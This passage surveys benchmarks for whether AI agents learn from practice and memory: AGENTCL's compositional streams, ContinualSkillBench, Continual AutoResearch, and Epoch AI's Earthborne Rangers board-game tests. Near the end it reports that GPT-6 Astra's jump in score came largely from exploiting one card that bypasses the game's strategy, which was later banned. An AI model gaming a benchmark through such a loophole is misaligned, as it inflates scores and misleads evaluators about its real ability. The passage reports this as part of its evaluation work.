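Even a perfect memory brings no gain if the tasks in a stream have little in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds two types of stream for coding, research with web sources, and language reasoning. In "compositional" streams, later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. "Naive" streams put tasks in sequence without guaranteeing such reuse. *AGENTCL* measures transfer gain, which is how much the earlier tasks improve performance on later ones.

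Good and bad memory designs performed nearly the same on naive streams but clearly differed on compositional ones. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made agents worse. To find out which design choices matter, Shu and colleagues also built MemProbe, an agent memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences. Their results mean that a gain on a stream designed for reuse is an upper estimate of what an agent would gain in ordinary work.

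The order of tasks can also make results misleading. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains, and they get harder as the sequence progresses. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, though the gain varied widely between models and domains. Because the subtasks get harder, a flat success rate may hide substantial learning, so a comparison with an agent that starts afresh is essential. For agents that run machine-learning experiments, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) separately measures how earlier tasks change the first attempt, later exploration and final result, so that a better start isn't counted as better learning.

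### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) isolates a model that starts strong. Agents played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game with 21 objectives, up to 30 times in a row, and could take notes. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over those playthroughs, while an expert human had reached 20 objectives. The newer models did score higher than models from a year earlier, but they did so from the beginning. They tried few of the available decks of cards and kept making the same tactical errors. When they got a strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking was not the only problem. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

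Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page defines a learning score as the best result from the last two playthroughs in a run of ten, minus the best result from a separate run of two. At the time of an outside audit in July, scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is approximate because Epoch AI compares a person's last two playthroughs with the first two of the same run. Players knew the first two would not count, which may exaggerate how much they learned.

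A sudden rise in the final score can also have a narrow cause. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessors largely because it exploited one card that lets players bypass much of the game's strategy. The best human player had also exploited this card, which Epoch AI has since banned.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports the same direction of change on other long tasks. The speed at which agents learn within a run doubled about every three months across model generations. Both benchmarks measure practice within one environment. An agent can spend many hours filling a notebook about Earthborne Rangers, but its notes on fatigue and card decks would be of little use in another game.
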